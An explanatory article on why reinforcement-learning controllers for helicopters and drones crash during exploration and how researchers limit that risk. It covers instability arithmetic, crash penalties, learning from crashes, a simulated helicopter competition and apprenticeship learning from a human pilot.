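# How an Aircraft Can Safely Learn to Fly Without a Prior Model

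## Why a learning aircraft is likely to crash

An aircraft learns to fly when a computer program finds, from experience, a rule for turning sensor readings into control inputs that keep it in the air. Engineers usually start instead with a model of how the aircraft responds to its controls, use it to design a controller, and test the controller in simulation before flying. This works badly when nobody has a good model. Abbeel, Coates and Ng point out in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* that no textbook model accurately predicts a helicopter's motion from its dimensions and specifications alone, though such models exist for most fixed-wing aircraft.

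A program that learns in flight doesn't need a prior model of the aircraft, but its early mistakes can cause a crash. An unstable aircraft leaves little time to correct a mistake, and most crashes do permanent damage. Unless someone tells the program in advance which control inputs will cause a crash, it can find out only by trying them.

### State, controls and stability

The state of an aircraft is the set of numbers that describes its motion at one instant. Ng, Kim and colleagues used twelve for a 3.6-metre Yamaha R-50 helicopter in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. Orientation consists of roll (tilt to one side), pitch (nose up or down) and yaw (the direction the nose points). An onboard computer estimated all twelve 50 times a second, and the controller chose new inputs at the same rate.

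A fixed-wing aeroplane has ailerons to control roll, an elevator for pitch, a rudder for yaw, and a throttle. Its tail also corrects pitch without any control input. According to the pilots' handbook of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, most aeroplanes are slightly nose-heavy, and the tail balances them by pushing down. If the nose drops, the aeroplane speeds up, the faster air pushes the tail down harder, and the nose comes up again. The FAA calls this first tendency to return static stability. Dynamic stability concerns whether the swings that follow grow or die away. A pilot can test both by trimming the aeroplane for level flight, nudging the nose down and letting go. AOPA, an American pilots' association, describes a similar exercise in which a light aeroplane climbs and descends several times over several minutes before it settles. The pilot still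 keeps the wings level with the rudder pedals, so the exercise demonstrates stability in pitch only. Even so, at a safe height a controller that does nothing to the elevator for a minute may do no harm.

A helicopter is less forgiving. According to FAA material on flight controls, its pilot tilts the main rotor with a stick called the cyclic, changes the thrust with a lever called the collective, and turns the nose with pedals that control the tail rotor. When a gust pushes the nose down, the nose tends to keep dropping, so *Basic Flight Maneuvers*, a chapter of the FAA's helicopter handbook, instructs pilots to fly the machine at all times. The controls also act with a slight delay. The attitude keeps changing for a moment after the stick returns to neutral, so a pilot who holds a correction until the nose looks level has held it too long. This delay makes learning harder for a program,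 because the effect it observes now may come from an input it gave several decisions earlier.

A helicopter's controls also don't act independently. The main rotor's torque would spin the body, so the tail rotor pushes sideways to stop it, and that push makes the whole helicopter drift. Ng and colleagues explain that a helicopter with a clockwise rotor must therefore lean slightly to the right to stay in place. A program that assumed a level helicopter stays still would let it drift away from its hovering point.

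A quadrotor, the common four-rotor drone, steers by changing the thrust of each rotor. Seen from the side, it resembles a bar with a rotor at each end. If the rotors produce thrusts f₁ and f₂ at a distance ℓ from the centre, the tilt angle θ obeys I·θ̈ = ℓ(f₁ − f₂), where I is the moment of inertia (the body's resistance to being turned) and θ̈ is the acceleration of the tilt. When the thrusts are equal, θ̈ is zero and a tilted drone stays tilted. Its thrust then points partly sideways, so it slides off and sinks. Real rotors never match exactly, and any constant difference makes the tilt grow with the square of time, so in practice a quadrotor soon turns over if its controller does nothing.

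### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program observes the state, takes an action (here, a set of control inputs) and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The program searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of present and future rewards. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. For hovering, Ng and colleagues used a penalty that grew with the squares of the distance from the chosen point, the speed and the control inputs.

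A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Some learners have a model, or build one from data, and can use it to predict an action's effect before taking it. Others adjust the policy directly from the rewards they receive, and learn about an action only by taking it.

Every learner has to divide its time between exploitation (acting as well as its current model or policy allows) and exploration (trying actions or states whose results it knows poorly). A standard exploration method, the ε-greedy rule, replaces the action that looks best with a random one in a small fraction ε of decisions. An aircraft that makes 50 decisions a second with ε = 0.1 would receive, on average, five random inputs every second. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such a rule may crash a helicopter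 constantly.

An aircraft can tolerate more randomness in some commands than in others. The simulated two-rotor drone in *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) had a moment of inertia numerically four orders of magnitude smaller than its mass. A small random change in total thrust therefore made it rise or sink gently, but noise of the same size on each rotor separately spun it past its attitude limit within a few 0.05-second steps. The solution was to have the policy command total thrust and the thrust difference between the rotors separately, with a much smaller scale for the difference, a choice that required knowledge of the drone's physics.

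### What designers supply before the first flight

Equations of motion are the most general kind of prior knowledge. They describe how any rigid body responds to forces, so only a few coefficients have to be estimated from flight data. Abbeel and colleagues began from such equations. Ng and colleagues fitted a more flexible statistical model, but they too built in facts that a program would otherwise have had to learn, namely that a helicopter facing east behaves like one facing north, rotated 90 degrees, and that roll has no direct effect on forward speed.

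A simulator goes further because it computes whole flights, and a policy can crash in it any number of times. Demonstrations, which are recordings of a human pilot or an existing controller, show inputs that worked and states in which an aircraft is known to survive. A working low-level controller handles the fastest part of the control task, typically by holding the rotation rate that the learner commands. Designers may also know limits within which the inputs do little harm.

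Systems that look like learners often have several of these at once. The helicopters of Abbeel and colleagues had equations, demonstrations and an onboard controller for yaw. *ASTER* (2026) describes a 315-gram quadrotor that flies loops with a 35-gram load hanging from a cable. Its policy was trained entirely in simulation and then flew the real drone with no further training. In flight, the policy runs 100 times a second on top of a conventional controller that tracks rotation rates. That controller is based on Betaflight, software that many hobby drones use.

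A system learns from scratch if its designers supplied no dynamics model, simulator, demonstration or working controller beforehand. Input limits are a border case, because every motor has a maximum but a narrow range can also supply prior knowledge. The drone in *To Learn or Not to Learn* could vary its total thrust only from 0.08 newtons below the hover value to 0.12 newtons above it, so the limits already gave the approximate thrust needed to hover. A claim that an aircraft learned from nothing therefore needs checking against the range of inputs it had, as well as what its designers left out.

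### How quickly an error grows

Engineers measure instability by the time a disturbance takes to double. A short doubling time means the aircraft is highly unstable, according to lecture notes from Seoul National University. A tilt that starts at θ₀ and doubles every T seconds grows to θ₀·2^(t/T) after t seconds, so it reaches a given angle θ after T·log₂(θ/θ₀) seconds.

Suppose the tilt doubles every 0.5 seconds and a gust or a poor input has left the aircraft 1° off level. The tilt is 2° after half a second, 4° after one second and 16° after two. It reaches 45° after about 5.5 doublings, or 2.7 seconds. A controller that decides 50 times a second has made about 137 decisions by then. Most of them come while the error still looks harmless, because the tilt takes less than 0.6 seconds, or about 29 decisions, to grow from 20° to 45°.

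The half-second is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, and the answer scales directly with it.

| Time to double | Time from 1° to 45° | Decisions at 50 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 1.4 s | 69 |
| 0.5 s | 2.7 s | 137 |
| 1 s | 5.5 s | 275 |
| 2 s | 11.0 s | 549 |

The doubling law holds well only for small angles, so the last column is rough. At a 45° tilt, a rotor producing its hover thrust supports 71% of the weight, so the aircraft accelerates downwards at 0.29 g and sideways at 0.71 g. It would need 41% more thrust to hold its height. At 60° it would need twice the hover thrust, the same figure the FAA gives for a level turn at that bank angle.

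Starting from a smaller error adds little time for recovery. The tilt doubles every half second, so a sensor that detects it at 0.5° instead of 1° gives a rescuer only an extra half second, and a rescuer who takes half a second to react loses that much time.

Flying higher gives a falling aircraft more time before impact. Without air resistance, a fall from height h lasts √(2h/g) seconds, which is about 1 second from 5 metres, 2 from 20 metres and 4 from 80 metres. Quadrupling the height doubles both the fall time and the impact speed, which is about 40 metres a second from 80 metres. The extra time helps a pilot or second controller that can already level the aircraft, but it does not slow the growth of the tilt, which reaches 45° in 2.7 seconds at any height. A policy that has never learned to level the aircraft could do so during a longer fall only by chance. Practising only at height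 also does not teach a program to land, because a wing has less drag near the ground and an aeroplane with too much speed floats along the runway.

A learner needs far more practice than these few seconds provide. In simulations for *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026), one policy took about 700,000 steps to learn to survive under strict rules for ending an attempt. At 100 steps a second, that is 1.9 hours of flight, or about 2,500 attempts if each lasted 2.7 seconds. The true number would be lower because attempts lengthen as the policy improves, but in real flight nearly every early attempt would end in a crash.

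### Mistakes that end the learning

A simulator can be reset after a crash. The helicopter that Ng and colleagues flew cost about $70,000, and they cite the danger and expense as their reasons for checking their model closely before relying on it for a controller.

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes an ergodic environment, one in which some policy leads from any state to any other, so a learner can recover from any mistake. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that this assumption fails for systems that can break while they explore. Most exploration methods also ignore safety.

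*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without the assumption. It considers a learner whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Such a learner must go on trying everything. If it keeps meeting situations in which some sequence of actions has at least a fixed probability of destroying it, it will carry out that sequence infinitely often, so it will be destroyed with probability 1. It can avoid this only if such opportunities stop arising. The paper calls that incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself has lost much of its power to act. The proof also assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever.

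This theorem defines optimality relative to the learner's current state. A wrecked drone therefore counts as performing optimally, because every input gives the same result.

The theorem concerns infinite time and a learner that rules out no computable world, so it does not predict when a particular drone will crash. An aircraft given equations of motion has most of those worlds ruled out before take-off. The theorem does show that caution has to come from something other than the drive to learn everything. In Cohen and colleagues' design, it comes from a mentor, who explores on the learner's behalf. In the limit, their agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

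Some crashes are easier to recover from. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone with rotors that can push in either direction. Its policy can bring the drone from any resting attitude on the ground to a steady hover above the same spot. For a small, intact drone of this kind, a fall can become another starting state. But the policy was trained in a simulator and relies on a conventional low-level controller, and it cannot fix a broken rotor or undo damage to whatever the drone fell on.

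### Why a penalty for crashing comes too late

A very large negative reward for crashing does not prevent the first crash, because a program without prior knowledge has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. García and Fernández call a state an error state if reaching it ends the attempt with damage to the learner or to anything else. They define the risk of a state, under a given policy, as the probability that flight from there ends in an error state. A program without prior knowledge cannot compute that risk.

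The size of the crash penalty has no effect on a simple learning program until its first crash, because the program uses the penalty only after receiving it. Such a program keeps an estimate Q of the return from each action in each state, with all estimates starting at zero. After each action, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Before the first crash, an input that would flip the helicopter and an input that would hold it steady both have an estimate of zero, whether the penalty is a thousand or a million. With α = 0.1 and a penalty of 1,000, the first crash lowers one estimate to −100. Starting every untried action at a very low value would not help, since the program has to choose an action at the beginning, when all of them are untried.

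A steep tilt or a fast descent precedes a crash, so a reward that penalises tilt gives the program a warning long before impact. Practical systems use such rewards. But whoever writes the reward already knows that tilt is dangerous, so the reward supplies prior knowledge. The penalty also doesn't show which input would correct the problem, and the program still has to find that input in the roughly 137 decisions that remain.

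Learning from crashes can still reduce their number. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) contrasts methods that need a known safe region, a safe default policy or the system's dynamics with a method that receives only a yes-or-no signal of whether a catastrophic failure has occurred. The results include the average number of catastrophic failures, which is a sensible measure for a robot that survives its falls. But a signal that appears only on failure cannot prevent the first crash, which is expensive when the aircraft is a $70,000 helicopter.

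A program that has a model can learn about fatal states by simulating them instead of entering them. In the experiments of *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), a user labelled synthetic trajectories, and the program learned to classify every unsafe state correctly without visiting one in training. The comparison programs could only request labels for states they had reached. They tended to avoid unsafe states, so they never learned about them and crashed often once in use.

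Ng and colleagues used a crash penalty of −50,000, but only in their simulator. The simulated helicopter received it when the calculation behind the dynamics model broke down numerically, which happens where too little recorded flight data lies near the simulated state. In effect, the simulator penalized the learner for entering regions that the human pilot had not shown it, even if the helicopter hit nothing there. A penalty like this can work before the first real crash because the pilot's data already indicates where the model can be trusted.

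### Helicopters in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, list safe exploration among the practical problems that AI developers should work on. Their first example is that robot helicopters "may run into the ground or damage property". They observe that common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid danger, because they choose actions at random or treat untried ones optimistically. They also say that a rule that consistently follows one bad plan over a longer stretch could do more harm than random inputs. This fits the physics above, because random errors partly cancel, while a steady push in the wrong direction does not.

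They also consider the practical fix of a hard-coded override that spins up the propellers to gain height whenever the helicopter comes too close to the ground. They say this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. The tilt example shows how easily designers can miss one. More thrust lifts a helicopter that is nearly level but only pushes it sideways at 90° of tilt, so an override that responds only to height would fail at an angle that an unstable aircraft reaches within seconds.

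Amodei and colleagues discuss the quadcopter under bounded exploration, which lets a learner act freely inside a region known to be safe. They suggest that it might explore safely far enough from the ground, because there will be "ample time for a human or another policy to rescue it". That rescuer must already be able to fly. Similarly, their remark that diving towards the ground is fine as long as one knows that one can pull out in time is attached to a method that requires both a trusted policy and a model of the environment. Exploratory actions may also come too often, or too fast, for a human rescuer to judge each one. At 50 decisions a second, a pilot on the ground can only watch the aircraft and decide when to take the controls.

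## Learning by trial in real flight with no simulator or teacher

The simplest precaution for a program that learns only by flying is to use an aircraft that can survive a crash. Lambert, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the Crazyflie, an open-source quadrotor that weighs 27 grams. Their program learned to control the drone's four motors without simulation or demonstrations. After training on about three minutes of the drone's own flight data, it could hover for up to six seconds.

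In model-based reinforcement learning, a program builds its own dynamics model. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites an earlier quadrotor that learned this way in real flight. Lambert and colleagues believe their quadrotor was the first to hover by this method with direct motor signals, only onboard sensors and no initial knowledge of the dynamics.

### The learning loop

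The Crazyflie's own controller normally runs 500 times a second. Lambert and colleagues bypassed it and sent motor commands by radio from a ground computer, 25 or 50 times a second. These rates are so low that a conventional controller they tuned by hand failed to keep the drone hovering.

Random motor commands produced the first data, which came to 124 points at 25 commands a second and 394 at 50, or about five and eight seconds of flight. The program then trained a neural network to predict the drone's motion one step ahead. The network's input was 52 numbers: nine sensor quantities (attitude angles and accelerations) and the four motor commands, for the current step and each of the three before it. It needs the earlier steps because the drone is still responding to old commands when a new one arrives. A Crazyflie motor takes about 250 milliseconds to go from rest to full speed, while a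 new command arrives every 20 milliseconds at the faster rate.

For each quantity, the network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ², which measures how far the true value is likely to fall from the mean. Training minimises, roughly, (μ − s)²/σ² + log σ², where s is the value the sensors then recorded. The first term penalises an error more heavily if the predicted variance was small, and the second stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. The sum is smallest when the variance equals the squared error. If the error is 2, the sum is 4 for a variance of 1, about 2.4 for a variance of 4 and about 3.0 for a variance of 16.

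Before each command, the program drew 5,000 candidates at random. Each candidate was a set of four motor settings, which the program assumed would stay constant for the next 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds at the faster rate. The network predicted the resulting motion, and the program added up a penalty for each candidate over the 12 steps. The penalty grew with the squares of roll, pitch and the rotation rates. The program sent the candidate with the lowest total penalty to the drone, read the sensors one step later and started again with new candidates. At 50 commands a second, this takes three million network predictions every second, so the method needed a powerful graphics processor on the ground.

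The motors ramped up on a fixed schedule for the first 250 milliseconds of each flight, and then the program took over. After every ten flights, the program retrained the network on the enlarged data set.

### How the flights ended

Lambert and colleagues describe 12 rounds of ten flights, which suggests about 120 flights at each command rate, although they give no total. The final networks trained on 9,655 points (193 seconds of flight) at the faster rate and 2,608 points (104 seconds) at the slower one. Over 120 flights, that is roughly 1.6 and 0.9 seconds of usable data per flight.

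At 50 commands a second, the drone showed little control in the first round after the random flights, but by the third round it was staying up for more than two seconds. Progress was fastest once the network had about 1,000 data points, which took only 20 seconds of flight to collect at this rate. The longest flights at both rates lasted more than five seconds.

Many early flights ended when the drone tilted more than 40°, and later ones often ended when it drifted into an obstacle. In both cases an emergency command stopped the motors to limit the damage. After the program reached its best performance, about 30% of flights still failed because of drift.

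The drone drifted because the program's inputs included attitude and acceleration but not position or speed. A level drone sliding sideways at a steady speed produces the same inputs as one that stays in place. A Crazyflie running its standard controller without outside position data also drifts into an obstacle within about the same time. Six seconds may therefore understate how well the program controlled attitude, but the flights don't show how long it could have kept the drone level in open space.

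Collisions also changed the drone. The motor settings needed to hover shifted by more than 10% after a crash, so the network's older data no longer quite matched the aircraft. Replacing parts helped only somewhat, because new parts change the dynamics too. The gyroscope also became noisier over the drone's life. The team tried 75 commands a second, and some early flights looked very promising, but after several collisions the drone no longer took off cleanly and they abandoned that data.

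Crashes also provided useful data, since they recorded extreme attitudes that a later policy might need to recover from. Flight time was still rising with more data when the experiment ended, but Lambert and colleagues considered it unrealistic to collect much more without a safer way of learning. Damage therefore limited learning even on a drone that survived its crashes.

### What the program did not have to learn

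The Crazyflie learned from scratch, but the program drew its candidate commands from a narrow window around each motor's known hover setting. The size of the window is a form of prior knowledge, like the limited thrust range in *To Learn or Not to Learn*. If the window covered a fifth of each motor's range, only about eight of 5,000 random commands drawn from the full range would have all four motors inside it. Without the hover setting, nearly all the candidates would have been useless.

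People also chose the objective. Designers have to know what hovering looks like to write an objective that rewards a level, steady attitude, and that objective would be wrong for a helicopter, which has to lean slightly to stay in place. An onboard filter that converted raw sensor readings into attitude angles became inaccurate after rapid throttle changes. Lambert and colleagues also used recorded data to compare networks with one to ten steps of history, and they chose four steps because that gave the lowest error.

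The predicted variance made training more stable, but the planning objective did not include it. The planner therefore did not penalize states where the model was uncertain, and the emergency stop was the only protection against a dangerous attitude. Lambert and colleagues proposed adding safety limits to the planning.

### Why prediction errors compound

To predict 12 steps ahead, the network has to use its own output as the next input. Its second prediction therefore starts from a slightly wrong state, and its third from a worse one. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the drone's instability multiplies any existing error by L at each step. After T steps the error is at most

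ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

A tilt that doubles every half second, as in the earlier example, grows by a factor of L = 2^0.04 ≈ 1.028 in each 20-millisecond step.

| Steps ahead | Time ahead | Error bound, in units of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 1 |
| 12 | 0.24 s | 14 |
| 50 | 1 s | 107 |
| 300 | 6 s | about 146,000 |

An error of 0.05° per step could thus become 0.7° over the program's 12 steps and about 5° over one second. A prediction of the whole six-second flight would be worthless. A learned network can do even worse, because a wrong prediction may lead to states for which it has no data, where its error per step is also larger. Lambert and colleagues found that when the network predicted changes in the noisy acceleration readings, its longer predictions became physically impossible. Predicting the accelerations themselves kept the predictions usable for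 longer.

Constant replanning limits the effect of prediction errors because every new sensor reading replaces the predicted state, so errors that build up over 12 steps never carry over into the next decision. They matter only if they change which candidate ranks best, and an error that affects all candidates equally does not change the ranking. Even a bad choice acts for only 20 milliseconds before the program can correct it. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, restart their short predictions from the latest measured state for the same reason.

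Replanning cannot correct errors in a quantity that the sensors don't measure, which is why the Crazyflie continued to drift. It also doesn't help much if the network makes the same error at every step, such as overestimating the thrust of a damaged motor. A higher command rate leaves less time for computation. The program could predict 12 steps ahead at 50 commands a second, nine at 75 and six at 100, so the time its predictions covered fell from 240 to 120 to 60 milliseconds.

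### Crashing on purpose

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately collected collisions as data for learning obstacle avoidance. Their aircraft, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, was a hobby drone that could already hover and follow commands for direction and speed. Its protective hull let it hit objects without damaging its rotors.

The drone took off, chose a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. It then used its camera to return to the starting point, and repeated this until a collision left it unable to recover. After the program learned a first policy from these flights, it used that policy to fly the drone and collect harder examples, because the drone now crashed only when the policy failed. The drone collided 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flight, or about once every 12.5 seconds.

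The collisions also saved the researchers from labelling the images by hand. The accelerometer detected each impact, and the program labelled images from the start of the flight as safe for flying straight and images from just before the impact as unsafe. It discarded the images in between. A neural network already trained to recognise objects in photographs then learned to tell the two kinds apart.

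In use, the network rated the left part, the whole and the right part of each camera image for safety. If going straight looked safe enough, the drone moved forward and turned towards the side that looked safer. Otherwise it stopped and turned until the way ahead looked clear.

Gandhi and colleagues tested this policy in six indoor spaces, with five flights per method in each. One comparison method estimated depth from the camera image, and another flew straight in the best available direction. Human pilots steered with a joystick and saw only the camera image. The table shows the average distance flown before a collision, in metres.

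| Space | Straight line | Depth estimate | Learned policy | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Wean Hall | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The learned policy flew further than the depth method in every space and further than the human pilots in the two hallways. Five flights per space is a small sample, and the drone had trained on the office floor and at the building entrance. The policy's advantage over the depth method was still large near glass, which depth estimates tend to treat as open space.

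The drone could collect this much data because its existing controller kept it in the air and usually let it fly back after a collision. The Crazyflie had no such controller, so a failure ended its flight. Gandhi and colleagues call the cost of catastrophic failure negligible because the hulls were cheap and easy to replace. With Ng and colleagues' $70,000 helicopter, losing one aircraft in every hundred collisions would destroy 115 aircraft, worth about $8 million.

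Learning by trial is riskier with a larger aircraft. If an aircraft is scaled up ten times in every dimension, its mass grows about a thousandfold but the cross-section of its structural parts only a hundredfold, so a large aircraft breaks in falls that a small one survives. A 27-gram drone that falls one metre hits the ground with about a quarter of a joule of energy. A 50-kilogram helicopter would hit with about 490 joules, which also endangers anyone nearby.

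### A competition that counted every crash

The Reinforcement Learning Competition, where research teams tested learning programs on shared problems, let researchers study risky exploration without wrecking a helicopter. Its hovering task used a simulated XCell Tempest, a model helicopter that Ng's group at Stanford had flown. Crashes during the test flights still counted towards a program's score, so the program couldn't explore freely during them.

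Each flight lasted up to ten simulated minutes, with ten decisions a second. At every step, the program lost points in proportion to the squares of its distance from the target, its speed and its other deviations. The flight ended in a crash if the helicopter moved more than 20 metres away, exceeded 5 metres a second along any axis, rotated faster than two turns a second or turned more than 30° from the target attitude. The program then lost the most points it could have lost in the remaining time.

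The penalty for an immediate crash was about ten million points. During practice for the 2009 competition, a good policy that stayed in the air lost about 216 points per flight, which would add up to about 4.3 million over a full competition of 20,000 flights. That is less than half the penalty for one early crash, so a mediocre policy that never crashed would outscore an excellent one that crashed once.

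Random exploration could not work on this task. In *Helicopter Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hayat tried random inputs on the 2014 version, and the helicopter crashed after two to seven decisions, or 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. A simple hand-written controller that came with the competition software kept the same helicopter in the air for the full ten minutes. Hayat wanted to solve the task without prior knowledge, but trained the initial policy to imitate this controller on a million randomly generated states and added no random noise to the policy's actions. The policy then took around 500 flights to converge, which is about 83 hours in the air if each flight lasted the full ten minutes.

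In the 2008 competition, the wind differed from one test to the next, and each program had 1,000 flights per test. The winning team had evolved ten neural network policies in advance, one for each of ten practice winds, by repeatedly altering networks and keeping those that flew best. In each test, its program flew each policy once and used the best for the remaining 990 flights. This was a safe way to explore because none of the ten policies crashed in any of the practice winds. Another team evolved its policy during the scored flights, starting from the supplied controller and allowing only small changes. Its helicopter still crashed three times, and the team came fourth.

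The winning team later got better results by learning a model. A cautious policy flew the helicopter once to collect data, the program estimated the coefficients of a known set of helicopter equations, and an evolutionary search then used the resulting model to find a new policy. The team had to repeat this after each flight because a model from a single flight was sometimes too inaccurate.

In 2009 the wind also varied during each flight, and trying all ten policies now led to a crash in about 10% of runs. The 2008 winners therefore tried only two of their most reliable policies and three new ones from a learned model. They also added a cautious policy that took over if the helicopter's position, speed or rotation rate left a narrow band around zero. Their entry had the best score in 19 of the 20 tests, but it crashed during its third flight in the remaining test, and the team finished second.

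The safeguard had detected the danger in time, but the cautious policy could not save the helicopter. Evolution had selected that policy for hovering well in still air, and it had learned little about recovery. When the team replaced it with the supplied hand-written controller, which hovered less accurately but resisted crashes better, the helicopter did not crash in 300 further runs. At 95% confidence, the true crash rate could still be almost 1% per run.

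All of these approaches relied on a policy that was safe in every wind. The team then varied the helicopter's own dynamics enough that no single policy was safe on every version. To find a policy that crashed rarely enough to collect the first data, evolution had to test each candidate on several simulated helicopters. This also required knowing the range of dynamics from which the test helicopter would come, which the designer of a real aircraft may not know.

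### Newer attempts on real drones

The six-second hover of 2019 still appears to be the best published result for a drone that learned to drive its motors from its own flight data without a simulator or prior equations, although a less prominent experiment may have done better. Ren and colleagues wrote in 2026 that improving low-level control through real-world experience "remains largely underexplored". Their drone started with a simple model, a policy trained on that model and a working controller for rotation rates. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) describes a quadrotor that adapted to wind within two or three policy updates, but it had learned to hover in simulation before its first flight.

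Researchers start in a simulator because learning to fly by trial takes so much practice. Blaha, Smeur and Remes (2024), in *Control of Unknown Quadrotors from a Single Throw*, cite a simulated quadrotor that needed about 300,000 interactions, or an hour of flight, to learn a satisfactory policy. They consider this far more than is safe and convenient without a simulator.

Their own method learns much less. It assumes the general form of the equations that relate the motors to the drone's motion and estimates only the 52 numbers in them. The program runs each motor in turn while the drone is in the air, measures the resulting changes in acceleration and rotation 2,000 times a second, and fits the numbers by least squares. A short burst of thrust can spin a small drone faster than its gyroscope can measure, and the program would lose track of the drone's attitude. To prevent this, the program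 cuts a motor's test short when the rotation uses up too much of the gyroscope's remaining range. After 450 milliseconds, a conventional controller uses the estimates to stop the rotation, level the drone and fly it to a chosen position.

The drone recovered in all 57 test launches, from arcs at least 3.5 metres high. An arc of that height lasts about 1.7 seconds, so identification took about a quarter of that time. To make the tests repeatable, a controller tuned in advance flew the drone into each arc, and then the program cut the motors and started with unknown parameters. Blaha and colleagues also had to know that the drone had four upward-pointing rotors and where its motion sensor sat.

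*Flying a Quadrotor with Unknown Actuators and Sensor Configuration*, a second paper by Blaha, Smeur and colleagues (2024), removed the need to know the sensor's position and orientation. Before the flight, a person throws the drone about a metre into the air with some spin and catches it. With the motors off, almost everything the accelerometer measures comes from the rotation, and the readings depend on how far the sensor is from the centre of gravity. A throw that spins the drone about one axis may leave the offset along that axis unknown, so the method needs a second throw that spins it about a different axis. In the flight test, the program also estimated the sensor's orientation to within about 3° on each axis, which was accurate enough not to degrade position control.

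## Learning a flight model from a human pilot

A program that needs a dynamics model could deliberately fly into the states its current model predicts worst. Kearns and Singh's E3 algorithm (2002), short for Explicit Explore or Exploit, learns this way. It first follows exploration policies that steer towards combinations of state and action it has modelled poorly, then switches to an exploitation policy once it determines that the model is accurate enough. Kearns and Singh proved that the time E3 needs to reach near-optimal performance grows only polynomially with the number of states.

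Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this guarantee requires an accurate model of every state the system can reach. On a helicopter some of those states are crashes, and E3 has no mechanism for avoiding a steep dive until it has modelled one. They added that the same method could cause an explosion in a chemical plant. Later variants of E3 treat poorly known actions as highly rewarding, but they still explore heavily at the start. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues objected more strongly in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, writing that exploration policies do not even aim to fly well and "would invariably lead to crashes".

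E3 would also be slow. Splitting each of a helicopter's twelve state numbers into ten ranges gives 10¹² states. At 50 decisions a second, visiting each once would take more than 600 years.

### The apprenticeship loop

Abbeel and Ng proposed that a human pilot supply the first data. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. The pilot flies the task several times. The program records every state and control input, and averages the total reward per flight.
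2. The program fits a dynamics model to all the data recorded so far.
3. It computes a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that model.
4. It flies this policy several times on the real helicopter and records those flights too.
5. If the policy's average reward is close enough to the pilot's, the program stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with the new data.

The program never flies a policy just to collect data. It learns about unfamiliar states only when a policy that looked good in the model takes the helicopter there. Abbeel and Ng point out that engineers often do something similar by hand. When a controller works in simulation but fails on the real machine, they adjust the simulator until it predicts the failure. A client who pays for each experiment may also prefer this method, because every flight is a serious attempt at the task.

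A demonstration can greatly reduce how much a learner has to search. The blog post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* gives the example of a task in which only one sequence of actions reaches the goal. A learner might memorise the sequence after seeing it once, but the number of attempts needed to find it by chance grows exponentially with its length. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible sequences.

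Abbeel and Ng's proof covers two kinds of model. In the discrete kind, states and actions form finite sets, and the program estimates the probability of each next state by counting. The other kind suits a helicopter better:

x_{t+1} = Aφ(x_t) + Bu_t + w_t

Here x_t is the state at step t, u_t the control inputs, and w_t random noise. A and B are matrices of unknown coefficients, which the program estimates by linear regression. The function φ can be non-linear, and the designer must choose it in advance, so it includes prior knowledge of how helicopters move. Ng's group had used a model of this form for a helicopter in 2004.

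### How wrong a model can be about a policy

The program chooses policies by their predicted reward, so it matters how far that prediction can be from the truth. The Simulation Lemma gives a limit for any policy π:

|U_M(π) − U_M̂(π)| ≤ H²εRmax + ηHRmax

- U_M(π) is the average total reward that π earns in one flight of the real helicopter, M.
- U_M̂(π) is the total that the model, M̂, predicts for the same policy. The left side is therefore the size of the model's error about π.
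- H is the number of time steps in a flight.
- Rmax is the largest possible reward for one step. The smallest is zero.
- ε is the largest error of the model within a chosen set of well-modelled combinations of state and action. For each of these, the model's probability for any outcome of the next step differs from the true probability by at most ε.
- η is an upper limit on the probability that a real flight under π leaves this set at some point.

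The first term comes from small errors inside the set. The predicted flight departs from the real one with probability at most ε at each step, and so at most Hε over H steps. A flight's total reward is between zero and HRmax, so a departure can change it by at most HRmax. Multiplying Hε by HRmax gives H²εRmax. The second term covers flights that leave the set, which happens with probability at most η and can also change the total by at most HRmax.

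A flight of H = 100 steps lasts two seconds at 50 decisions a second. With Rmax = 1, a perfect flight earns about 100 points. If ε = 0.0005 and η = 0.02, the first term is 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5 points and the second is 0.02 × 100 = 2 points. The model's estimate of the policy's score can therefore be wrong by at most 7 points out of about 100.

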